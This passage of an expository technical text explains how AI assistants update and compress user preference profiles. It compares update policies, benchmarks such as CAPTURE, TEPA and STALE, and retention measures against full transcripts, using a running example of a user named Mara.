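| She has two preferences | "Only at weekends." | Give each preference its condition |
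| The profile writer made a mistake | "It was cauliflower." | Delete the claim that she ate meat |

"Do you eat meat now?" would be a worse question, because Mara could answer yes whether she has given up her diet or only relaxes it at weekends.

In *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), 40 people sorted their own preferences in much the same way. They talked with an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, they labelled every preference that a model had extracted from their messages as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. A genuine preference may be old or new, so a system still has to compare it with earlier entries to detect a change. Participants labelled only what the model had extracted, so their labels don't cover any changes it missed.

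### How quickly entries go stale

Suppose each entry in a profile has a 3% chance every month of ceasing to hold, and nobody updates the profile. The share of entries that still hold after a year is

$$0.97^{12} \approx 0.69.$$

A profile of 40 entries would then contain about 12 stale ones, though this result depends heavily on the assumed 3%. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 56 users of an assistant that orders food, books trips and finds local services. Each user has about 41 preferences and averages 48 changes. About 36 of these add a new preference, which doesn't make an older entry false. The other 12 remove or modify an existing one. If those 12 changes are spread evenly over the average user's history of 4.3 years, the monthly rate is about 0.6%, and a profile of 40 entries would have about three stale ones after a year. But the researchers designed these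 changes, so they are weak evidence about how quickly real people change.

Some entries also go out of date much faster than others, which an average rate doesn't show. If half of the 40 entries never change and each of the others has a 6% chance a month of going out of date, about ten will be out of date after a year, all of them in the changeable half. Mara's current work project is therefore worth checking more often than her allergies.

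Hossain and colleagues build this difference into their system. They separate lasting values, preferences tied to a context, and short-term goals, and reduce the system's confidence in each at a different speed. After t days without new support, the confidence in an entry is

$$c(t) = c_0\, m\, e^{-\gamma t}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the initial confidence and $m$ is an adjustment the system learns to make from the conversation. The fading rate $γ$ is 0.01 a day for lasting values, 0.1 for contextual preferences and 0.5 for short-term goals, so if $m$ stays the same, confidence halves in about 69, 7 and 1.4 days. When the researchers let the system learn these rates, all three drifted towards 0.08 and the system followed fewer genuine changes.

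The rates may not suit a profile that lasts for years, because they were chosen using simulated conversations in which the gap between events never exceeded 14 days. If Mara mentioned an allergy once and had no reason to repeat it, the system's confidence in it a year later would be less than 3% of its original level. The system could still retrieve the entry, because confidence makes up only a fifth of the retrieval score, but a safety fact shouldn't lose weight just because nobody has mentioned it again.

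### Five update policies

There are five common policies for handling a new message that seems to contradict an old one, and each gives a different result in the steak example.

| Policy | Mara's profile after the steak | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "Eats meat" | One exception erases a preference she still has |
| Append with dates | Both statements, from weeks 3 and 6 | The assistant has to work out which one holds every time |
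| Keep both versions, each with a condition | "No meat on weekdays, meat at weekends" | The condition may be a guess based on one Saturday |
| Revoke on conflict | "Doesn't eat meat", until enough evidence contradicts it | A real change can take too long to register |
| Rewrite the whole summary | "Mostly avoids meat but enjoys steak" | Details blur or disappear, along with the older text |

Overwriting works well when the person announces a change. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' simulated users says that fruit teas have become too sweet and asks for watermelon flavour "from now on". An update can replace the profile's old line about fruit tea with a narrower one.

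The policy works badly when both preferences are still valid. Hossain and colleagues compared their system with a memory that replaces any contradicted entry with the new claim. In simulated conversations where a user wanted different things in two settings, their system correctly narrowed the existing entry at 71% of the switches, compared with 4% for the overwriting memory. The comparison favors their system because the overwriting memory had no way to store a narrower version. But a product that overwrites has the same limitation and would replace "price first" with "comfort first" as soon as Mara booked a trip with her father.

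A policy that adapts quickly also tends to react to remarks that shouldn't change the profile. Hossain and colleagues tested this with sarcasm, typos and weak hints. A memory that favours recent messages followed 86% of genuine changes but also accepted 41% of these false ones. The overwriting memory followed 82% and accepted 24%, while their own system followed 84% and accepted 9%. Their system's advantage was therefore mostly in keeping correct entries unchanged.

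Appending new entries to a profile erases nothing, but it leaves the assistant to resolve any contradictions with the old ones. A test of revocation shows that this can be worse than remembering nothing.

### Revoking an entry

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, store each entry under a key, which identifies what it is about, together with a value. For Mara, the key might be "meat at dinner" and the value "no". New evidence with the same value counts as support, and evidence with a different value counts as conflict. The system then estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

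$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2},$$

where s is the number of supporting observations and f is the number of conflicting ones. The system revokes an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also revokes an entry when at least three outcomes are available for the key and the entry's recent success rate falls below 34%. A revoked entry no longer reaches the assistant, but it remains in an archive, and the system can restore the preference if new evidence supports it again.

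Suppose Mara has turned down meat four times and then cooks a steak. Her entry has a q of 5/7, or 0.71, and stays active, which is right if the steak was an exception. By this measure alone, she would have to eat meat 11 times before the system revoked the entry. The check on recent outcomes is much faster: if it covers her last three dinners, two with meat are enough to revoke the entry.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tasks where the right choice of tool changes without warning. During a complete reversal, when the old choices no longer worked, their system succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 21.0% for one that kept every past entry active. A version with real files gave nearly the same results.

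Overwriting also scored 21.0%, because in this test it replaced an old choice only after a new one had succeeded. An old choice could therefore keep failing without being replaced. On another benchmark, which stated each new fact directly, overwriting did as well as revocation. If Mara writes "I eat meat again", overwriting is enough. Revocation is more useful when the only evidence is that she keeps rejecting the assistant's suggestions.

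A short argument explains how memory can do worse than no memory. Let ξ be the probability that the assistant retrieves a stale entry and η the probability that it then follows it. If b is the benefit of the entries that still hold, memory does net harm when

$$\xi\,\eta > b.$$

Suppose 12 of a profile's 40 entries are stale, each request draws on one entry at random, and the assistant follows that entry 90% of the time. Then ξη, the share of answers that follow a stale entry, is 0.27. The profile would do net harm if its valid entries improved fewer than 27 answers in 100.

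The 95% is a best case because the drift tests used fixed programs in place of language models and fixed rules to identify each entry's key. In real conversation, choosing the key is a large part of the problem. If "price first" and "comfort first" both have the key "flights", they look like a conflict, and the system may revoke a correct entry. Including the travel companion in the key prevents this. Zhou and colleagues similarly add the user's context to the key for preferences.

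The default settings also suit repeated trials better than personal statements. A new entry needs three supporting observations before it becomes active, so saying "I don't eat meat" once would have no effect. A profile should accept a direct statement immediately and require repeated observations only when the evidence comes from behaviour.

Before activating a new entry, one version of the system tests whether it helps on a relevant task, does no harm on a task where it shouldn't apply, and doesn't affect unrelated areas. Similarly, before adding "eats meat" to Mara's profile, the profile writer could use her past reactions to check whether the new line predicts her choices at dinner better than the old one does.

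### Rewriting the summary

A model can rewrite the whole profile after each session instead of editing entries one by one. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving a model its current summary and the latest records. The model had to keep what was still valid, change what the records contradicted, add what was new, and stay within about 4,096 tokens. The new summary then replaced the old one.

The benchmark contains 819 tasks, and each model attempted every task four times. The table compares the rewritten summary with two alternatives. In one, the model could read the user's full history. In the other, a retrieval system searched the history for up to eight passages that resembled the request.

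| Share of tasks completed | Full history | Rewritten summary | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 47.4% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

Chen and colleagues tested 27 model configurations, counting some models twice because they ran them with and without extended reasoning. Fourteen did better with a rewritten summary than with the full history, which doesn't quite fit the paper's conclusion that most models do worse when they rely on memory. The six configurations that scored highest with the full history all did worse with the summary. The summary seems to help models that struggle with long text but deprive the strongest ones of some detail. Rewriting beat retrieval in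 23 of the 27 configurations.

One simulated user shows why retrieval has trouble with changing preferences. She switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March, came to love durian in the summer and stopped eating pork late in the year. The rewritten summary included each change. But three months after she gave up spicy food, the retrieval system still returned her old orders of hotpot and hot-and-sour noodles, because it ranked passages by similarity to the request, regardless of date. It later returned old orders of pork-trotter hotpot without the message in which she ruled out pork.

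Retrieval also missed a preference that had never changed. The user wanted deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3. When she asked for a sweet soup, the retrieved passages mentioned durian but not the rating requirement, and the assistant ordered from a shop rated 4.0. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the difference, but a similarity search would have the same difficulty with any standing rule that the request doesn't mention.

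Repeatedly rewriting a profile also introduces errors, which accumulate because each new summary starts from the last one. Suppose every rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping any given line. After a year of weekly rewrites, only about 59% of the lines would remain, since $0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$. A 40-line profile would have lost about 16 lines, more than the 12 that became stale in the earlier example. A designer can limit this loss by occasionally rebuilding the profile from the transcript, which requires keeping the transcript.

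Better updating would solve only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's correct current preferences, the DeepSeek and Claude models still scored only 52.7% and 51.2%.

### Changes the person only implies

All these policies depend on noticing that an entry may be out of date. If Mara mentions that her father's doctor has forbidden him to fly, the assistant should stop planning comfortable flights for the two of them, even though she said nothing about seats or prices.

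A new message can invalidate an older entry without the user saying so, which *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls an implicit conflict. In its main example, a user cycles to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user doesn't mention cycling again, but an assistant shouldn't recommend a bike for this week's commute.

The cycling case is a propagated conflict, because a change in one thing (the leg) affects another (the commute). There are also conflicts about a single fact. A user who used to live in Seattle, for example, signs a lease and sets up utilities in Portland. The benchmark has 400 conflicts, half of each kind, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each conflict, Chao and colleagues ask three questions:

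- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false assumption requests a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request asks for a commute plan for the week.

Another model judged whether each answer took the change into account, and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table averages the scores over both kinds of conflict. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

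| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models that read the history** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
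| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| **Memory systems** | | | | |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| mem-0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| LiCoMemory | 8.5% | 1.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Zep | 6.5% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| A-mem | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

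Almost every system went along with false assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized most of the changes when asked directly, but when a question was based on the old situation, it usually answered as if nothing had changed. Propagated conflicts were also harder than conflicts about a single fact. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92% for single-fact conflicts and 69% for propagated ones. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

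Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions. Even with that evidence, it failed 56% of them, as well as 99% of the questions with a false assumption, so forgetting the new information was not the main problem. Part of the cause was how LightMem updated its memory. When a new message arrived, it retrieved the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

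CUPMEM, the researchers' own system, makes this decision as soon as the new message arrives. It also checks areas the message doesn't mention but the change could affect, such as the user's routines after an injury. A model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown. The assistant can use stale entries only as history and can't treat unknown ones as true. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it scored only 37.5% on ordinary requests, well below Gemini, so knowing that an entry is stale doesn't guarantee a suitable plan.

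Every scenario contains a real change, so these scores don't measure whether a system retires entries too eagerly. Such a system would lose no points on this benchmark, yet it would delete Mara's diet after one steak. Some of the changes are also debatable. In one scenario, the user has settled in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved, but a person might first think of a holiday. Even the broken leg only suspends the cycling, so a good entry would record that the user can't cycle for now, and the assistant would ask again in a few months.

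Chen and colleagues describe users who temporarily prefer lighter meals because of an illness, or whose preferences during pregnancy end with the pregnancy. These users may never say that the preference has ended, so the assistant may have no evidence of the change. If the profile includes the reason for a preference, the assistant can at least estimate when to check whether the preference still applies.

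### When to ask

The right policy for updating a profile depends on how the user's preferences change, which the assistant usually can't know in advance. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of change. An abrupt change happens in a single message, and a gradual one appears over three to five messages. In a recurring change, the user alternates between two preferences. In a context switch, the user holds two preferences at the same time, each in a different setting.

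The table shows the loss in usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each system picked from 32 possible answers after the change. A loss of 0 means the system picked the best answer.

| Memory | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring | Context switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Recent messages | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Overwriting | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
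| CAPTURE | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

For abrupt changes, favouring recent messages worked as well as CAPTURE, which is much more complicated. CAPTURE did better when a memory had to hold two preferences at once or wait for more evidence. But the differences are small, and the paper reports 0.31 for recurring changes in one place and 0.27 in another, so the exact values should be given little weight. Most of the real changes that CAPTURE missed were ones the user had only hinted at.

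Hossain and colleagues also tested the system on HorizonBench, an independent benchmark of 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months. The system resolved 72% of contradictions, compared with 65% for overwriting and 58% for recent messages. It revised outdated beliefs no better than the memory that favours recent messages (78% against 79%).

For each new claim, CAPTURE can keep the old entry, add a new one, narrow the old one, revise it, hold the claim back until there is more evidence, or ask the user. A held claim doesn't affect answers, and it expires after 14 days without support. This would work if Mara's steak was an exception. But if she eats steak once a month, each claim would expire before the next one arrived, and her profile would never include the habit.

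The system asks when none of the actions is clearly the best, with a target of at most one question in twelve turns. Hossain and colleagues give a simple condition for when a question is worthwhile. Let e be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, κ the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the cost of a wrong guess, and ε the chance that the answer is misleading. The assistant should ask if

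$$e > \kappa + \varepsilon.$$

They derive this for distinguishing a real change from a false claim planted by an attacker, but it also applies to other choices between two explanations. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the steak was an exception, so e is 0.3. If asking a question is a tenth as bad as guessing wrong, and Mara's answer has an 8% chance of being misleading, the right-hand side is 0.18. This is less than e, so the assistant should ask. If it were 90% sure, e would be 0.1 and it shouldn't ask. For an allergy, a wrong guess is so harmful that κ is close to zero, and even a small doubt justifies a question.

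Current models tend not to ask users for missing information. Chen and colleagues included tasks in which the right choice depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. In one, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but not in the afternoon orders a coffee for a meeting without giving the time. Claude models averaged 46.0% on ordinary tasks and 27.4% on tasks like this one, and the other model families they reported showed similar gaps. An open question in Mara's profile, such as whether she eats meat now, should therefore come with an explicit instruction to ask her before suggesting dinner.

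If she answers that she eats meat only at weekends, the profile writer can replace this with a rule and a date:

> On weekdays, suggest recipes without meat. At weekends, meat is fine. Mara confirmed this in week 7.

A later reader can tell from the date how old the confirmation is. The original messages stay in the transcript in case the new rule also turns out to be wrong.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

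Commercial assistants combine several of these policies, and their developers change the details often. In 2025, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, some added at the user's request and some by the model. Users could view the list and delete individual items. From April, ChatGPT could also draw on past chats. Users could turn this off, but they couldn't edit what it had learned line by line.

Claude wrote a summary of the user's past conversations and updated it about once a day. Users could read and edit the summary, and each project had a separate one. Gemini had a page where users could add, edit and delete saved information. From August 2025, Gemini could also use earlier chats.

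A list of saved items can keep an old entry about Mara's diet beside a newer one that contradicts it. A regularly refreshed summary can resolve the contradiction, but it may also drop her exact words. Deleting a line from either may not be enough if the assistant can still read the chat it came from. Mara would do better to correct the line and tell the assistant, in a new message, what she eats now and when.

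## Measuring what the profile loses compared with the transcript

Each time a model writes or rewrites Mara's profile, it can drop something that her messages contain. A good way to measure this loss is to test how much worse a predictor does when it reads the profile instead of the transcript. Reading the two texts side by side would show what is missing, but not whether it matters. For example, the assistant doesn't need a line about her weekend plans, but a line about her father's comfort changes which flight it books.

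### The same questions, answered three times

The experiment needs one predictor and one set of held-out judgements. Under the same instructions each time, the predictor answers every question three times: with no information about the person, with the profile, and with the full transcript. If $a_0$, $a_p$ and $a_t$ are the shares of right answers in the three runs, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a_p - a_0}{a_t - a_0}.$$

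Suppose a model guesses 50 of Mara's next 100 choices correctly without knowing anything about her, 65 when it reads her profile and 70 when it reads the transcript. The profile adds 15 right answers and the transcript adds 20, so retention is 75%. Dividing 65 by 70 would overstate retention at 93%, because it would count the 50 answers the model gets right without a profile.

Retention can be negative if the profile misleads the predictor. It can also exceed 100%, because some models use a short summary better than a long record, even though a faithful profile can't contain more about Mara than the messages it came from. Retention therefore measures how much a particular predictor can get out of each text, and may differ for another predictor.

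### Counting information instead of right answers

Accuracy ignores how sure the predictor was. If Mara books the comfortable seat, a predictor that thought this 51% likely and one that thought it 95% likely both score a point. Sorensen and colleagues use a finer measure called predictive V-information, which starts from the uncertainty that remains after the predictor has read something about the person:

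$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R, X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[r,x](y)\big].$$

X stands for the questions, Y for the person's answers and R for whatever the predictor reads about the person, such as a profile. Lowercase x, y and r are particular values of these. $f[r,x](y)$ is the probability that a predictor f gives to the person's actual answer. The negative logarithm of this probability measures surprise, and is larger when the probability is lower. $\mathbb E$ is the average over people and questions. $\mathcal V$ is the set of predictors being considered, such as every version of one language model that training could produce, and inf is the lowest average surprise any of them can reach.

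The information in R is the amount by which it lowers this uncertainty, with ∅ for no information about the person:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing, X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R, X).$$

Retention is then the information in the profile divided by the information in the source. For example, on a single question with two options, the predictor might give Mara's real choice a probability of 50% with no information, 80% with the profile and 90% with the transcript. With base-2 logarithms, the uncertainty is 1 bit, 0.32 bits and 0.15 bits. The profile removes 0.68 bits and the transcript 0.85, so retention is 80%. Accuracy would show no loss, because the predictor picks the right option from either text.

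Because nobody can search every possible predictor, Sorensen and colleagues approximated the best one by training a 9-billion-parameter model separately for each kind of input. Separate training makes the comparison fairer because each version learns to predict from its own kind of text. They trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half, using five random splits.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information on each of four large datasets, which cover political and social opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Two smaller datasets gave results too noisy to rely on. But profiles written by two smaller Gemma models gave no significant benefit on the toxicity data.

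These profiles came from ratings, not dialogue, and the predictor only had to guess more ratings of the same kind, so it is fairly obvious what such a profile should contain. With Mara's chats, the next question could be about a flight or a dinner, so a profile written from them may well keep less of what turns out to matter.

### A two-hour interview in bullet points

The largest test with spoken interviews is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). This is the Stanford study in which, as Deng and colleagues pointed out, the interview and survey overlap. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American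 survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision, in which Claude Opus 5.5 predicts the survey answers.

In the revision, Park and colleagues reduced the overlap by comparing every survey question with every interview question and removing 27 near-duplicates, which left 150 survey questions. With the duplicates included, accuracy from the interview would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

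| What the predictor had | Accuracy on survey questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview with a random 80% removed | 67.1% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Full interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
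| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Compared with demographic details alone, the summary raised accuracy by 8.3 points and the full interview by 9.0, so the summary retained about 92% of the interview's gain. The published accuracies are rounded and are equally consistent with 91%. For the Big Five personality traits, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.73 using demographics, 0.82 using the summary and 0.83 using the interview, so retention was about 90%.

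The baseline uses demographic details, which give a little information about the user. If it were random guessing instead, which scores 35.2%, retention would be 98%. A weaker baseline moves retention closer to 100% even though the profile hasn't improved, so a retention figure is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the baseline.

A random fifth of the unsummarized transcript kept about 74% of the gain, which makes the summary's performance less impressive. People evidently reveal the same things several times in a two-hour interview, so a summary can miss many remarks and still predict well.

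It also helps that a single fact can answer many questions. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the transcripts of 200 participants and found that the interview stated the answer to 10.5% of a person's survey questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which almost certainly means this person has no supervisor at work. A portrait that just called the participant resilient would lose that fact, which a bullet point would preserve.

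A true and readable description of a person may help little in predicting their responses. Participants wrote paragraphs describing themselves as they might to a stranger, and one mentioned liking sports, nature, travel and new restaurants. The predictor did slightly worse with these paragraphs than with demographic details.

Other profiles may not reach 92%, because these summaries listed the key questions and answers in the interview and so were closer to an abridged transcript than to a short description of a person. Park and colleagues made them to find out whether the predictor relied on how people spoke or on the facts. They call the test exploratory and say their exploratory tests covered a random 100 participants, so a difference as small as 0.7 points is uncertain.

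High retention also doesn't mean that the profile captures most of the person. Demographic details score 19.1 points below people's own consistency. The full interview closes 9.0 points of that gap and the summary closes 8.3, both less than half.

### When the full record does better

Other researchers have found larger losses. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. For each of 500 people, they gave three small open models up to 766 survey answers and had them predict 183 other answers from the same person.

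In one version, the models read the original questions and answers, laid out as chat turns. The researchers call this "dialog", although the material is a questionnaire. In the other version, the models read a prose summary of the same answers. The summaries averaged about 2,760 words, far longer than most profiles, and used 36% as many tokens as the original answers.

A prediction close to the real answer earned partial credit, so one that was a step off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The rank correlation in the table separately measures how well the predictions reproduced the order of people's scores on each question.

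| Model, given all available answers | Accuracy, summary | Accuracy, original answers | Rank correlation, summary | Rank correlation, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 75.9% | 76.2% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 with reasoning | 74.3% | 76.7% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 72.5% | 77.3% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 with reasoning | 70.3% | 78.8% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 | 65.7% | 75.5% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
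| Ministral 3 with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.6% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The original answers gave higher accuracy in all six cases, by 0.3 to 9.8 points, but a higher rank correlation in only three. The summaries therefore seem to have lost more information about exact positions on a scale than about differences between people. One woman had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. Her summary said only that she does not react annoyed, so a reader can't tell whether she chose the lowest option or the one above it. Mara's profile could lose the strength of a preference in the same way, if "I'd pay a little extra for an aisle seat" became "prefers aisle seats".

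Lost detail probably explains only part of the gap. When the models received only the 38 demographic answers, a summary had little to compress, yet Gemma 4 with reasoning switched on still scored 10.3 points higher with the original format than with prose. With all the answers, the difference was 8.5 points. Some models seem to handle a list of questions and answers better than prose, perhaps because the list shows them the form their own answer should take. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this problem by training a predictor for each format, whereas Kinzinger and Hartmann used the models without further training.

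The no-information baseline is available only for Qwen 3 without reasoning. It was about 65%, so the summary's retention for that model was roughly 97%. Retention was presumably much lower for Ministral 3, which was less accurate with a summary of every answer than with the 38 demographic answers in their original form (68.7%).

### Summary or search at equal length

A summary that performs worse than a record several times its length may still be the best use of the space, so a fair comparison gives every method of shortening the same number of characters. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) does this with invented users and generated conversations averaging about 157,000 characters. Each of its 180 questions pairs a new request from the user with four possible responses, only one of which suits that user.

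Hayashi and Shin shortened each history in three ways. They cut it off after a fixed number of characters, had GPT-5.6-terra summarize all of it without seeing the new request, or kept only the sentences most similar to that request. GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 then picked a response. Hayashi and Shin call retention the "gain recovered".

| What the model read | Accuracy, GPT-5.6-terra | Retention | Accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 | Retention |
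|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 0% | 21.7% | 0% |
| First 8,000 characters | 30.0% | 43% | 31.1% | 29% |
| Summary, 2,000 characters | 36.7% | 72% | 41.7% | 61% |
| Retrieved sentences, 2,000 characters | 37.2% | 74% | 46.7% | 76% |
| Summary, 8,000 characters | 43.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 87% |
| Retrieved sentences, 8,000 characters | 40.6% | 88% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Full history | 43.3% | 100% | 54.4% | 100% |
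| Only the relevant passage | 58.9% | 167% | 70.0% | 148% |

At 8,000 characters, about 5% of the history, the summary and the retrieved sentences both came close to the full history, and neither was clearly better. At 2,000 characters, the summary lost more, and Claude Opus 5.5 did significantly worse with it than with the full history.

Accuracy also depends on which model writes the summary. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 10 to 12 points lower at the larger limit, partly because that model's summaries used only about half of the space allowed.

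The last row of the table shows that the models scored 15.6 points higher with only the passage that revealed the relevant preference than with the full history, apparently because the rest of the conversation interfered. The full history is therefore not an upper limit, and a profile with 100% retention has only matched a predictor that failed to use much of what the person had said.

Retrieval has the advantage of selecting text after the request is known. Even so, the 8,000 retrieved characters included part of the relevant passage for only 61% of the questions. Retrieval also doesn't give Mara a text she can read and correct. Hayashi and Shin suggest testing a combination of the two methods, because the methods failed on different kinds of question.

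### Rare details and high averages

Suppose the transcript adds 20 correct answers about Mara and the profile adds 18 of them, so retention is 90%. Retention weights every question equally, so it would be 90% whether the two lost answers were about her favourite tea or her allergy to penicillin. A profile that omits the allergy could even reach 100% if no test question covers medicines.

A breakdown by type of question shows that such losses occur. These are Claude Opus 5.5's results with 8,000 characters:

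| Type of preference | Nothing | Summary | Retrieved sentences | Full history | Retention of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user | 16.7% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 136% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 3.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 56% |
| Health and medical | 10.0% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 63% |
| The user asked the assistant to forget it | 56.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 0% |
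| All six types | 21.7% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 87% |

The summary did better than the full history for typical users and much worse for atypical ones. One user preferred modern skincare products to traditional Ayurvedic remedies but talked mostly about art. The summary described the user's taste in art at length and left out the skincare preference. Both models chose the wrong response when they read the summary, but chose correctly when they read the retrieved sentences.

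The summary did worst on requests to forget something. With GPT-5.6-terra, the summary's overall retention was 100%, but accuracy on these questions was 40% with the summary and 47% with no context. The summary probably kept the preference but dropped the later request to forget it, though Hayashi and Shin didn't test this. If Mara asked the assistant to stop bringing up her medicine, a summary like this could cause it to keep mentioning it. There are only 30 questions of each type, so the percentages are rough, but both models showed large losses on these requests and on preferences that go against the stereotype.

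A profile can have high retention even if it doesn't describe one particular person. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into groups that each shared a single profile. On the toxicity and opinion data, eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on opinions. If Mara were given one of the eight shared profiles instead of her own, predictions would hardly get worse on average, but none of the eight would mention her father. On the other two large datasets, people were harder to group, and shared profiles predicted less well than individual ones.

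The choice of questions can also make a loss look small. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided their questions into thirds by how often Qwen 3 answered correctly with no information about the person. On the easiest third, accuracy was between 88% and 91% however much information the model was given. On the hardest third, where the person's answer was usually not the common one, giving the model the full record instead of demographic details raised accuracy by 8.6 points. A designer who tests Mara's profile mostly on requests that everyone would answer alike will see little difference between a good profile and a bad one.

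Retention is therefore worth calculating separately for health, money, travel and any other area where the assistant will act. The designer can also list the questions that the predictor answered correctly from the transcript but incorrectly from the profile, then look for the facts missing from the profile. Some of these differences will be due to chance. When Park and colleagues ran their interview predictions twice with identical settings, 4% of the survey answers changed, or about six of the 150 questions. Running the predictor twice on the transcript shows how many answers to expect to change when no information has been lost.

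Checking directly for details the profile must keep, such as an allergy, is safer than relying on any average score. The designer writes one question for each such detail and requires the predictor to answer all of them correctly from the profile.

### A transcript that predicts nothing

Retention divides the profile's gain by the transcript's gain, so it becomes meaningless when the transcript's gain is close to zero. In Su and colleagues' study, the full transcript raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and the summary lowered it by 0.4, so retention is −50%. Differences this small could be due to chance, and a few different answers could have changed that figure to 200%.

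Park and colleagues had the same difficulty when their participants played five economic games for real money. In one, a player decided how much of five dollars to give to another participant. In others, players chose whether to trust a partner or contribute to a shared fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting their choices was 0.27 with demographic details, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers combined. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice also gave 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21, so better predictions were possible, but using the interviews didn't produce them.

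The likely reason is that the transcripts lacked the relevant evidence, so a more careful summary would not have helped. No participant had said how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases.

The interviews do slightly better on a different measure, the correlation between predicted and actual choices across people within each game. It averaged 0.11 with the interview and 0.04 with demographic details, compared with 0.44 when people repeated the games. A profile that preserved all of this small gain would have a retention of 100% but would still predict poorly how generous someone is.

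The designer should therefore check the transcript's gain before calculating retention. If the full record of Mara's conversations predicts her choice of flights no better than a guess, the designer should ask her about past trips before rewriting the profile.

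## Testing the profile against the person's later judgements

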